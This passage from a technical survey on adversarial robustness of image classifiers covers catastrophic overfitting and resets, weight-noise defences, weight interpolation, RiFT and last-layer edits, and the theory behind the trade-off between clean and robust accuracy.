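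Pan then evaluated networks at points along the straight line from the average to the current weights, generating new FGSM attacks on the images at each point. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along any line. After the collapse, however, accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% from the average weights to the current ones. Gradient descent on the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back to the robust ones, and Pan describes the collapse as a drift in a direction where that loss is flat.

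This describes the collapse well but does not fully explain why it starts. The loss is flat because the FGSM perturbations have stopped working, as happens with gradient masking. Over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, the FGSM direction increasingly diverged from the PGD direction. Images with small margins lost their robustness first. After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack was still 86%, so a weak test would have missed the problem.

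Pan proposes a gated reset as the remedy. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its previous best, the program replaces the current weights with their moving average. It then waits at least three epochs before another reset and allows at most five resets. The 8-point threshold lies between the largest dip in healthy runs, 6.5 points, and the smallest first dip in a collapse, 9.6 points.

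Resetting works only if the averaged weights are still robust, so Pan combined it with a modified form of FGSM training that penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images. All four CIFAR-10 runs with resets succeeded, with a mean accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack, while two of the four runs without resets collapsed to about 7.5%. The best earlier fast method in the benchmark scored 50.10%, and multi-step training with averaging scored 50.49%. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for multi-step training. Clean accuracy was between 79.3% and 80.6%.

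The timing of the first reset matters a great deal. In the one run that needed resets, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 delayed the first reset by one epoch, by which time the averaged weights had begun to deteriorate, and led to 7.94%. Resetting at epoch 18 without any measurement gave 49.99%, so the recovery comes from returning to the averaged weights rather than from the measurement.

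Pan also tried pulling the weights towards their average throughout training. The pull acted every eight steps and grew with the disagreement between the two networks' predictions. At a low strength, four of five runs reached about 50%, but one collapsed to 7.14% because the pull never activated. At 2.5 times that strength, the pull destroyed training in the only run, which ended at 8.15%. Pan's explanation is that a constant pull also undoes useful learning, since the average always lags behind the current weights.

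The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, the method in which Pan measured the drift. Accuracy under AutoAttack reached only 38.34%, no better than averaging the weights without resets, because the average eventually drifts too. On CIFAR-100 the program never triggered a reset, so the good result there (27.15%, compared with 26.64% for the best earlier fast method) comes from the modified training. Pan also notes that four successful runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. One network without resets collapsed on test images while still doing well on the held-out ones, and the gate would not have detected that.

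Lin uses weight perturbations against the same problem, adapting them during training to disrupt the shortcuts that produce false robustness.

### Random noise in the weights at test time

AWP restores the weights after every step, but parametric noise injection leaves noise in the finished network. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, replace each weight v with

v + αη,

where η is a fresh random number with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights. Adversarial training learns the noise level α along with the weights. The network draws new noise for each picture it classifies, so its logits vary even if the picture doesn't. They reported better robustness against PGD, Carlini–Wagner and several black-box attacks.

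A network needs to train with noise to stay accurate when noise is added at test time. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02 at test time reduced the accuracy of a network trained without noise to chance. Training with noise restored clean accuracy. Increasing the standard deviation to 0.07 improved measured robustness but lowered clean accuracy again.

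An attacker needs a perturbation that works for most draws of the noise, so the attack has to average gradients over several draws, as with stochastic activation pruning. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between draws. A single draw gives the correct sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 25 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 and gives the correct sign 69% of the time, and averaging 1,000 draws almost always gives the correct sign. Without averaging, PGD therefore moves many such pixels in the wrong direction at each step.

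Popovic and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with and without this averaging. They used a ResNet-50 on 100 classes with 25 draws per step, and a small transformer, DeiT-S, on all 1,000 classes with five draws per step. For each network, the ℓ∞ budget was the same in training and testing. The table gives percentage accuracies for weight noise with one learned level per layer. The attack is 10-step PGD with five restarts. Averaging makes no difference for networks without noise.

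| Network and budget | Clean | PGD, one draw | PGD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 82.90 | 65.44 | 65.44 |
| ResNet-50 with noise, 2/255 | 83.16 | 70.26 | 62.70 |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 78.12 | 50.94 | 50.94 |
| ResNet-50 with noise, 4/255 | 82.02 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 65.04 | 27.24 | 27.24 |
| DeiT-S with noise, 4/255 | 68.77 | 31.07 | 25.90 |

The gains under PGD disappear when the attack averages its gradients. At 4/255, ResNet-50's apparent gain of 9.7 points becomes a loss of 6.4. Every noisy network was less robust than its noise-free counterpart under this attack, including those with noise on the activations or separate noise levels for each channel or weight. A few kept an advantage of one or two points under FGSM with averaging, but PGD is the stronger attack. Averaging over more draws might lower the scores further, particularly for DeiT-S.

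The noisy networks have higher clean accuracy, by 3.9 points for ResNet-50 at 4/255. This is likely because the noise also weakened the attack used in training, so the networks learned from easier images.

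## Editing a trained classifier

Changing the balance between clean and robust accuracy through adversarial training normally requires retraining the whole network. Editing a trained network is much quicker. An edit can mix the network's weights with another network's, retrain a single layer, or replace the last layer. Most of the edits that help start from an adversarially trained network.

### Mixing the weights of two networks

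Take an ordinary network with weights θ_clean and a robust one with the same architecture and weights θ_robust. Interpolation sets every weight to

θ = (1 − w)θ_clean + wθ_robust,

so w = 0 gives the ordinary network and w = 1 the robust one. If a weight is 0.2 in the first and 0.6 in the second, it becomes 0.3 at w = 0.25. Averaging within one training run uses the same arithmetic on successive versions of one network. The result is again a single network, so it classifies as fast as before, and changing w needs no further training.

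In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained two transformers of 86 million weights each on ImageNet, one on clean images and the other on adversarial images perturbed by up to 4/255 in ℓ∞ norm.

Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a vision transformer whose clean and robust versions share nearly all their weights. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and adds one extra token whose values it learns during training. This one has two versions of the extra token, one for clean images and one for attacked images. Each version has 768 numbers, and interpolation changes only those. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with 40-step PGD as the attack.

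| w | Independent networks, clean | Independent networks, PGD | Shared weights, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.64 | 0.00 | 83.76 |
| 0.1 | 78.56 | 0.01 | 83.69 |
| 0.2 | 43.25 | 0.14 | 83.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 81.49 |
| 0.8 | 1.38 | 0.06 | 79.14 |
| 0.9 | 28.72 | 8.56 | 78.63 |
| 1 | 76.88 | 56.19 | 78.25 |

An equal mix of the two independent networks' weights classifies clean images about as accurately as guessing. Giving the ordinary network's weights even a 10% share of the mix lowers the robust network's accuracy under PGD from 56.19% to 8.56%. When the networks share weights, clean accuracy changes gradually, and so does accuracy under PGD, which goes from almost zero at w = 0 to 52.19% at w = 1 in Rebuffi and colleagues' plot.

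At w = 1, the robust end of the range, the shared network has 49.55% accuracy under a stronger mixture of attacks that includes AutoAttack, compared with 54.15% for the separate adversarially trained network. However, its clean accuracy is 1.4 points higher than that network's at w = 1, and 1.1 points higher than the ordinary network's at the other end.

Averaging the predicted probabilities of the clean and robust versions gave a better trade-off than averaging their tokens, but it takes two passes through the network per image. Averaging predictions also works for networks that share only their list of classes. MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a robust and an ordinary classifier. It has the smallest clean-accuracy gap of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compares at 8/255, at 4.27 points below the best ordinary model.

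### Why a shared origin matters

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, but it can ruin an average. For example, the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

returns x. Its two neurons have incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons gives −1 and 1 in both layers, and the network still returns x. But the average of the two versions has only zeros as weights, so it returns 0 for every input. A quarter of the way from one version to the other, the output is already down to x/4.

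Nothing in independent training makes two networks put similar neurons in the same positions. If both come from one trained network, a given neuron usually has a similar function in each, and brief fine-tuning changes the weights little. *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* describes networks with a common starting point as often staying in a "compatible basin", a region where mixing their weights does little harm. This is an explanation of experimental results and doesn't guarantee that mixing will work. Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theory for why sharing weights makes interpolation work.

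Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, combined networks that had a common origin instead of shared weights. They took a transformer adversarially trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned a copy on clean images for between a third of an epoch and three epochs, and mixed the weights of the two to make a "model soup", a network whose weights are a mix of several others'. Clean and robust accuracy again changed smoothly as the mix shifted from one network to the other.

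The same method can combine resistance to attacks in different norms. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues started with a WideResNet-28-10 trained against ℓ∞ attacks. They fine-tuned one copy against ℓ2 attacks and another against ℓ1 attacks, each for ten epochs, then mixed the three versions. The best mix correctly classified 42.0% of the images under all three kinds of attack, compared with 47.2% for a network trained against all three together. However, the owner of the mix can shift the balance between the norms without more training.

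Some mixtures of weights were slightly more robust than any of the networks they combined. The CIFAR-10 network was most robust to ℓ∞ attacks when its weights were a weighted average of 90% the original and 10% the version fine-tuned for ℓ2. These tests used 40 steps of the PGD variant in AutoAttack rather than the full set of attacks, so small gains may disappear under a stronger test.

### RiFT

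RiFT, short for robust critical fine-tuning, retrains one layer of an adversarially trained network on clean images. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, look for a layer that can change without much harm to robustness. They score layer i by

criticality(i) = [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ 0.1‖θᵢ‖ of R(θ with Δ added to layer i) ] − R(θ),

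where θᵢ stands for the layer's weights and R for the average loss on attacked images. AWP uses a similar worst-case change to the weights during training. RiFT uses it afterwards, to choose a layer:

1. Attack the images once with 10-step PGD and keep the results.
2. For one layer at a time, freeze all the others and change its weights in the direction that raises the loss on these attacked images, by at most 10% of their length. The rise in loss is the layer's score.
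3. Fine-tune the layer with the lowest score on clean images for ten epochs, with all other layers frozen.
4. Interpolate between the original and the fine-tuned weights. Keep the point with the highest clean accuracy among those whose robust accuracy is at most 0.1 points below the original.

The scores vary widely between layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change to the least critical layer raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The worst change to the most critical layer raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, to nearly zero.

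Zhu and colleagues prove that the score is an upper bound on how much fine-tuning can raise the robust loss. The proof assumes that the fine-tuned weights stay within the 10% limit, which step 3 does not enforce. It also assumes that the score is the true maximum, but step 2 does not update the attacked images as the weights change, so the computed score can be too low. In practice, the score is therefore a guide to choosing a layer rather than a guaranteed bound.

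The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255, in per cent.

| Network | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.46 / 53.63 | 83.44 / 53.65 | 57.10 / 30.15 | 58.74 / 30.17 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.23 / 55.31 | 85.41 / 55.34 | 58.67 / 30.50 | 60.88 / 30.58 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 87.41 / 55.40 | 87.89 / 55.41 | 62.35 / 31.66 | 64.56 / 31.64 |

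Clean accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, it rose by 1.5 to 2.5 points. Accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images also rose by similar amounts. On CIFAR-10, the gains were smaller after better adversarial training. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES gained 0.33 points, and one trained with AWP gained 0.39. On CIFAR-100, the network trained with AWP still gained 2.04 points.

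Robust accuracy hardly changes because step 4 rejects any point where it falls. But Zhu and colleagues measured it only under 10-step PGD, and S2O shows that accuracy under PGD can rise while accuracy under AutoAttack falls. They also used test images to choose among versions of the network, which could explain a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point, but probably not a gain of two percentage points.

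They then fine-tuned other parts of the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Layers fine-tuned | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Least critical | 83.44 | 53.65 |
| Two least critical | 83.41 | 52.47 |
| Three least critical | 83.59 | 52.22 |
| Five least critical | 83.70 | 52.35 |
| Most critical | 83.36 | 52.48 |
| Last | 83.35 | 52.75 |
| All | 83.56 | 52.66 |

Fine-tuning on clean images improves clean accuracy by about two points whichever layers are tuned, so the choice of layer matters only for robustness, where it makes a difference of about one point. The worst change to the most critical layer would lower robustness by 53 points, so fine-tuning evidently does not move the weights in anything close to the worst direction.

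Fine-tuning several layers loses about as much robustness as fine-tuning the whole network. Zhu and colleagues explain that each layer's score is measured with all other layers fixed, so it does not limit the harm from changing two layers together. The selection in step 4 may also contribute to the gap between one layer and several. The figures for the least critical layer come from after that step, and its rule would have rejected every other row in the table. Plots of the whole interpolation path support choosing the least critical layer over the most critical one. For two, three or five layers there is only one point each, and a point closer to the original weights might have kept more robustness.

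### Replacing the last layer

The last layer is the easiest to replace because it is small and no other layer depends on its output. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reports that a ResNet-50 with 27% robust accuracy on ImageNet kept most of that robustness when its last layer was replaced with one trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images. The resulting classifier was less robust than one adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch but had considerably better clean accuracy.

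Keeping the robust layers also keeps some of the loss in clean accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues trained new last layers for CIFAR-10 on top of two ImageNet transformers. Clean accuracy was 90.95% with the adversarially trained transformer and 96.07% with the ordinary one.

A more radical edit changes the formula of the last layer. Normally the logit for class i is the inner product of the picture's features z, the numbers entering the last layer, with the weights for that class. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaces it with

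logitᵢ = −‖z − cᵢ‖,

where the prototype cᵢ is a typical list of features for class i. Wang argues that a change in the features alters distances less, relative to their size, than inner products. In a ResNet-50, the features were on average almost exactly at right angles to the weights of the wrong classes. Those inner products are therefore close to zero, and a small change is large by comparison.

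But the label depends on the differences between logits, not on the relative change in each. For two fixed prototypes,

‖z − cⱼ‖² − ‖z − cᵢ‖² = 2(cᵢ − cⱼ)·z + ‖cⱼ‖² − ‖cᵢ‖².

Choosing the nearest prototype therefore gives the same label as an ordinary linear layer with weights 2cᵢ and constants −‖cᵢ‖². Using distances cannot by itself make the classifier robust, so any real gain has to come from better prototypes or from what the other layers learn. This makes one of Wang's results look suspicious, and gradient masking is a likely explanation. A ResNet-34 with a distance-based last layer and no adversarial training kept high accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD, while accuracy collapsed in the same network with the usual last layer.

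Wang's final design, the ℓ2 reclassifier, uses a learned linear map to combine two kinds of prototype. One is a running average of each class's features over the training images. The other is the average of the features of the images in the current batch that the old last layer assigns to that class. The prototypes therefore change from batch to batch, and an image's label can depend on which other images are in its batch.

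This design defeats standard attacks for a reason unrelated to robustness. When a small change to the picture switches the old layer's label, the batch prototypes shift abruptly, and the gradient does not reflect this. Wang found that using the batch prototypes alone produced only apparent robustness. The proposed test attacks two substitutes, the network with its old last layer and a smooth version of the reclassifier that uses class probabilities instead of definite labels. It then runs the resulting images through the real reclassifier and adds Square Attack. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy after these attacks, in per cent, at 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

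| Dataset and network | Old last layer | ℓ2 reclassifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.9 / 67.7 | 91.8 / 69.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7 / 74.1 | 91.9 / 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 73.1 / 38.6 | 72.9 / 39.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 73.6 / 42.7 | 73.6 / 43.1 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 78.5 / 58.3 | 78.0 / 60.6 |

Wang does not report a score for the reclassifier before the surrogate attack, so it is unknown how much a standard attack would overstate its robustness. The closest comparison is with a plain distance-based layer, which appeared to add 4.6 points on the CIFAR-100 WideResNet-28-10 under APGD-CE alone, whereas the reclassifier added 0.8 points under the full test.

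The remaining gains are uncertain too. Only Square Attack used the reclassifier's own output, and images that fool a substitute do not always fool the real model. The CIFAR tests covered a quarter of the test images, with 40 attack steps instead of 100. Wang also gave the reclassifier one or two epochs of adversarial fine-tuning but compared it with the published networks, which did not get this extra training. Fine-tuning the old last layer in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from the new formula.

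### MeanSparse and the gain that disappeared

MeanSparse edits the activations of an adversarially trained network without changing its weights. It records the average and spread of each channel's activations, then replaces any activation within a set distance of the average with the average itself. If the average is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1, then 0.46 and 0.57 both become 0.5, while 0.65 stays the same. The idea is that these small variations contribute little to clean accuracy but carry much of an adversarial perturbation.

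As with rounding, a perturbation can push an activation over the threshold. If the activation moves from 0.59 to 0.61, the output moves from 0.5 to 0.61. The output is constant between the thresholds, which masks the gradient, so a fair test needs an adaptive attack like the one that exposed the weakness of thermometer encoding. RobustBench now lists results from such an attack. Accuracies are in per cent, for an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255.

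| Dataset and network | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-100, original | 75.22 | 42.67 | 42.66 |
| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse | 75.13 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to add 1.6 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, but under the adaptive attack both edited networks are slightly less robust than the originals. The 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison is therefore an overestimate, and RobustBench ranks the unedited network first on both datasets. MeanSparse's scores on ImageNet and in ℓ2 also need to be checked with an adaptive attack, because AutoAttack alone missed the weakness here. The ℓ2 reclassifier's gains are about the same size as the CIFAR gains that disappeared under the adaptive attack.

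### Adding weight differences

If two networks share a starting point, it may be possible to copy robustness from one to the other by arithmetic. Let τ be the change in the weights that adversarial training caused, θ_robust − θ_start. Adding it to a network that someone has fine-tuned for a different task gives

θ_new = θ_target + λτ,

where λ sets the strength. When the target is the starting network itself, this is the same as interpolation with w = λ. Otherwise it relies on the further assumption that the change useful for one task is also useful for the other.

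Recent work supports the idea, though mostly outside image classification. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) transfers the weight changes produced by adversarial training between robot-control models specialised for different tasks, without adversarially fine-tuning the recipient. It rescales the changes first, because their size affects the result. *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) uses weight differences to make networks tolerate low-precision storage, and cites earlier work that did the same for corrupted images. Tolerating low precision or image corruption does not require a network to withstand an attacker who searches for inputs it misclassifies. For image classifiers, the recipient would need to be tested with AutoAttack after the transfer.

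### What an edit can do for an ordinary network

Small edits can change a network's behaviour precisely. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) describes edits that change how a classifier treats a whole class, with under 1.5 seconds of training on a single example. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) derives the smallest change to a weight matrix that adds a chosen output y whenever the input is t. Among all matrices ΔW with ΔW t = y, the one with the smallest Frobenius norm is

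ΔW = y tᵀ / ‖t‖².

For t = (1, 2) and y = (1, 0), ΔW has rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0). It adds y to the output for t and nothing for an input at right angles to t, such as (2, −1). *Backdoor as Probe* uses the edit to plant a signal in CLIP that helps a separate defence while the network is in use. The edit is not meant to make CLIP robust by itself.

The same formula can reduce a layer's sensitivity. With t = v₁, the direction that W stretches most, and y = −(σ₁ − c)u₁, it gives the clipping step from the section on layer norms. Clipping is therefore the smallest edit that reduces the stretch in that direction to c. But an ordinary network has many sensitive directions, which differ from picture to picture, and an attacker needs only one. Removing them all would also remove information that the later layers use, as kernel smoothing did.

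Croce and colleagues note that fine-tuning for one or a few epochs can adapt a robust network to attacks in another norm, but does not work well when it starts from an ordinary network. HYDRA made an ordinary network more robust just by removing weights, but it chose which weights to remove using a form of adversarial training.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained a network with two tokens. Swapping one for the other replaces 768 of the network's 86 million numbers and raises accuracy under PGD from almost zero to 52.19%. This is not a counterexample, because the shared weights had learned from attacked images throughout training, and the token only determines how the network uses them. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained on the same mixture of clean and attacked images with a single token, the network had 82.37% clean accuracy and no robustness.

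Editing can do more for an adversarially trained network, because its owner can trade some robustness for clean accuracy or, with RiFT, recover a little clean accuracy with no measured loss of robustness. The gains are still small. RiFT raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 from 87.41% to 87.89%, closing about a sixteenth of the gap to the roughly 95% that Zhu and colleagues give for an ordinary one.

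## Why robustness costs clean accuracy, and how much of the cost is avoidable

In Bunzel's comparison, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks lose 7 or 8 points of clean accuracy on average. Better training could recover this accuracy if the drop comes from too few images, too few weights or a badly chosen loss function, but not if the images make it unavoidable. Some proofs show that the drop is unavoidable and others that it is avoidable, but they don't contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions about the images.

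### Useful but fragile features

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial task in which a classifier must lose clean accuracy to become robust. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers, called features. The reliable feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because η is small, a single weak feature barely helps predict the label.

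Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average is 0.03y plus noise with standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. But an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The average then has the correct sign only 0.1% of the time. The same budget isn't enough to change the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses only x₁ has clean and robust accuracy of p.

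Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ on this task satisfies

robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p)

if the attacker's budget is at least 2η. For p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% allows at most 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 19% robust accuracy, and a clean accuracy of 96% allows at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches.

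The factor p/(1 − p) comes from two kinds of example whose features are indistinguishable. The first has label 1 and a correct reliable feature, but the attack has made its weak features look like those of label −1. The second is unperturbed, with label −1 and a wrong reliable feature. The classifier has to give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. For p = 0.95, the first kind is 19 times as common as the second, so each point of clean accuracy given up allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

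More training data doesn't help, because the limit also applies to a classifier that knows the exact distribution. But the limit depends on three assumptions: the reliable feature is sometimes wrong, no other robust feature corrects its mistakes, and the attacker can reverse all the weak features at once. Real images may violate any of these assumptions.

The evidence from real images is indirect. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gives weight even to pixels that are only weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one ignores pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the more strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness. They also found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly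 on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training sets. This fits the theory, since a network needs many images to learn which weak features are useful.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) generalises the argument to any loss linear in the features. For such a loss, the trade-off comes entirely from the non-robust features and is small if they contribute little to clean accuracy. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, removing high-frequency detail, an obvious candidate for a non-robust feature, reduced accuracy less than half as much as adversarial training did.

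Wang attributes part of the trade-off to the last layer's sensitivity to small differences between features, which helps the network separate similar classes but also makes it vulnerable to adversarial examples. However, a linear layer, which scores classes using inner products, can assign the same labels as a layer that uses distances to fixed prototypes, so using inner products does not alone make the trade-off unavoidable.

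### Boundary error and the TRADES loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of images that the network labels correctly but that an attacker can push across a decision boundary within the budget. One of their networks had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Its clean error was therefore 15.08%, and its boundary error was at least 28.31%.

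This equation holds for every classifier by definition, so it doesn't prove that reducing one part increases the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example where it does. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can always reach the next strip, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, but no attack can lower its accuracy.

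Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

average of [ L(f(x), y) + β × max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ],

where f(x) stands for the predicted class probabilities. The term L(f(x), y) rewards correct predictions on clean images. The term with β penalises differences between the predictions for the clean and the perturbed image, whether or not they are correct. Standard adversarial training, by contrast, compares the prediction for the perturbed image with the correct label and has no separate term for clean images.

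Adjusting the weight β (1/λ in the original paper) became the usual way to set the balance between clean and robust accuracy. The table gives accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.031, and a small convolutional network on MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.1.

| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
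| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 99.35 | 93.21 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 99.24 | 95.57 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

As β grows, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under PGD by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises accuracy under PGD by only 6.0.

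On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by only 0.25 points across the whole range of β. A larger MNIST network, trained with TRADES for a budget of 0.3, had 99.48% clean accuracy, compared with 99.50% for the same network with ordinary training. Under 1,000 steps of PGD, the TRADES network's accuracy was 95.60%. A network can therefore be made robust on an easy dataset with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and an explanation of the trade-off has to account for the much larger loss on CIFAR-10.

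### The distance between classes

If an attacker's budget were large enough to change an image of one class into an image of another, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance in each. Restricted ImageNet contains only some of the ImageNet classes.

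| Dataset | A test and a training image | Two training images | Budget ε | Two training images, in multiples of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

These distances exclude a few bad examples, such as an SVHN image that appears twice with different labels. Every remaining pair of images from different classes is more than twice the attack budget apart, so an attacker can't move both to the same point.

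Yang and colleagues then prove that a robust and accurate classifier exists. It gives each input the class of the nearest clean image. Let 2r be the smallest distance between clean images of different classes. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label does not change. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual limit on perturbation size.

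They conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in these datasets. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features of the two classes overlap, and the attacker's budget is at least as large as the distance between the class means. Neither condition seems to hold for the images in the table.

But the proof assumes access to every possible picture of every class, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. A large ℓ∞ distance is also easy to achieve, since two pictures are far apart if a single colour value differs a lot. Apart from near-duplicates, images with different labels would probably still be far enough apart if someone assigned the labels at random, yet nobody could learn to predict random labels for new images. The measurements are therefore evidence that a robust classifier exists, but not that it can be learned from the available data. Tsipras and colleagues had noted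 that networks may depend on fragile features even where a perfect robust classifier exists.

The strongest evidence that learning is the problem comes from comparing training and test images. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly labelled 99.84% of clean training images and about 93% of those attacked with 10-step PGD. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The ordinary network's clean accuracy fell much less between training and test images, from 100% to 93.81%. A network of this size can be accurate and robust on the same 50,000 images, but what it learns generalizes poorly to new ones. Robust overfitting probably explains part of the drop in accuracy under attack.

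If poor generalisation causes the loss, methods that improve generalisation should reduce it. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers inside the network to zero during training. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network with β = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. The network's clean accuracy was 4.0 points below an ordinary network's when neither used dropout, and 2.6 points below when both did. On CIFAR-10 with β = 6, dropout raised accuracy under PGD by 3.7 points but clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, and the gap stayed at about 9 points.

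### The loss function in Lipschitz-limited networks

Networks made of 1-Lipschitz layers usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for classification, the Lipschitz limit itself is not the cause. If an ordinary network g has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, then g/1,000 is 1-Lipschitz and has the same accuracy and robustness, since rescaling the logits changes no label. The paper also reports a 1-Lipschitz network trained to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels, so the limit hardly restricts what such a network can fit.

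The limit does restrict how far apart the logits can be, which matters because of the usual loss. For two classes, with y equal to 1 or −1 and a single output f(x) whose sign gives the label, the cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + exp(−τ y f(x))),

where the temperature τ is normally 1. An ordinary network can make this loss as small as it likes by enlarging its weights. A 1-Lipschitz network can't, so it keeps trying to widen the margins of images that it already labels correctly.

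Suppose one image is misclassified, with y f(x) = −0.1, and another is correctly classified, with y f(x) = 0.1. At τ = 1, the slope of the loss is 0.525 for the misclassified image and 0.475 for the other, so the two influence training almost equally. At τ = 100, the slopes are about 100 and 0.005, so the misclassified image has far more influence.

A higher temperature therefore favours clean accuracy over wide margins. As τ approaches zero, minimising the loss amounts to maximising the average signed margin. Béthune and colleagues prove that a classifier that maximises this average can be wrong almost half the time, even when the classes don't overlap. The hinge loss, max(0, m − y f(x)), offers similar control, because widening an image's margin beyond m doesn't reduce the loss.

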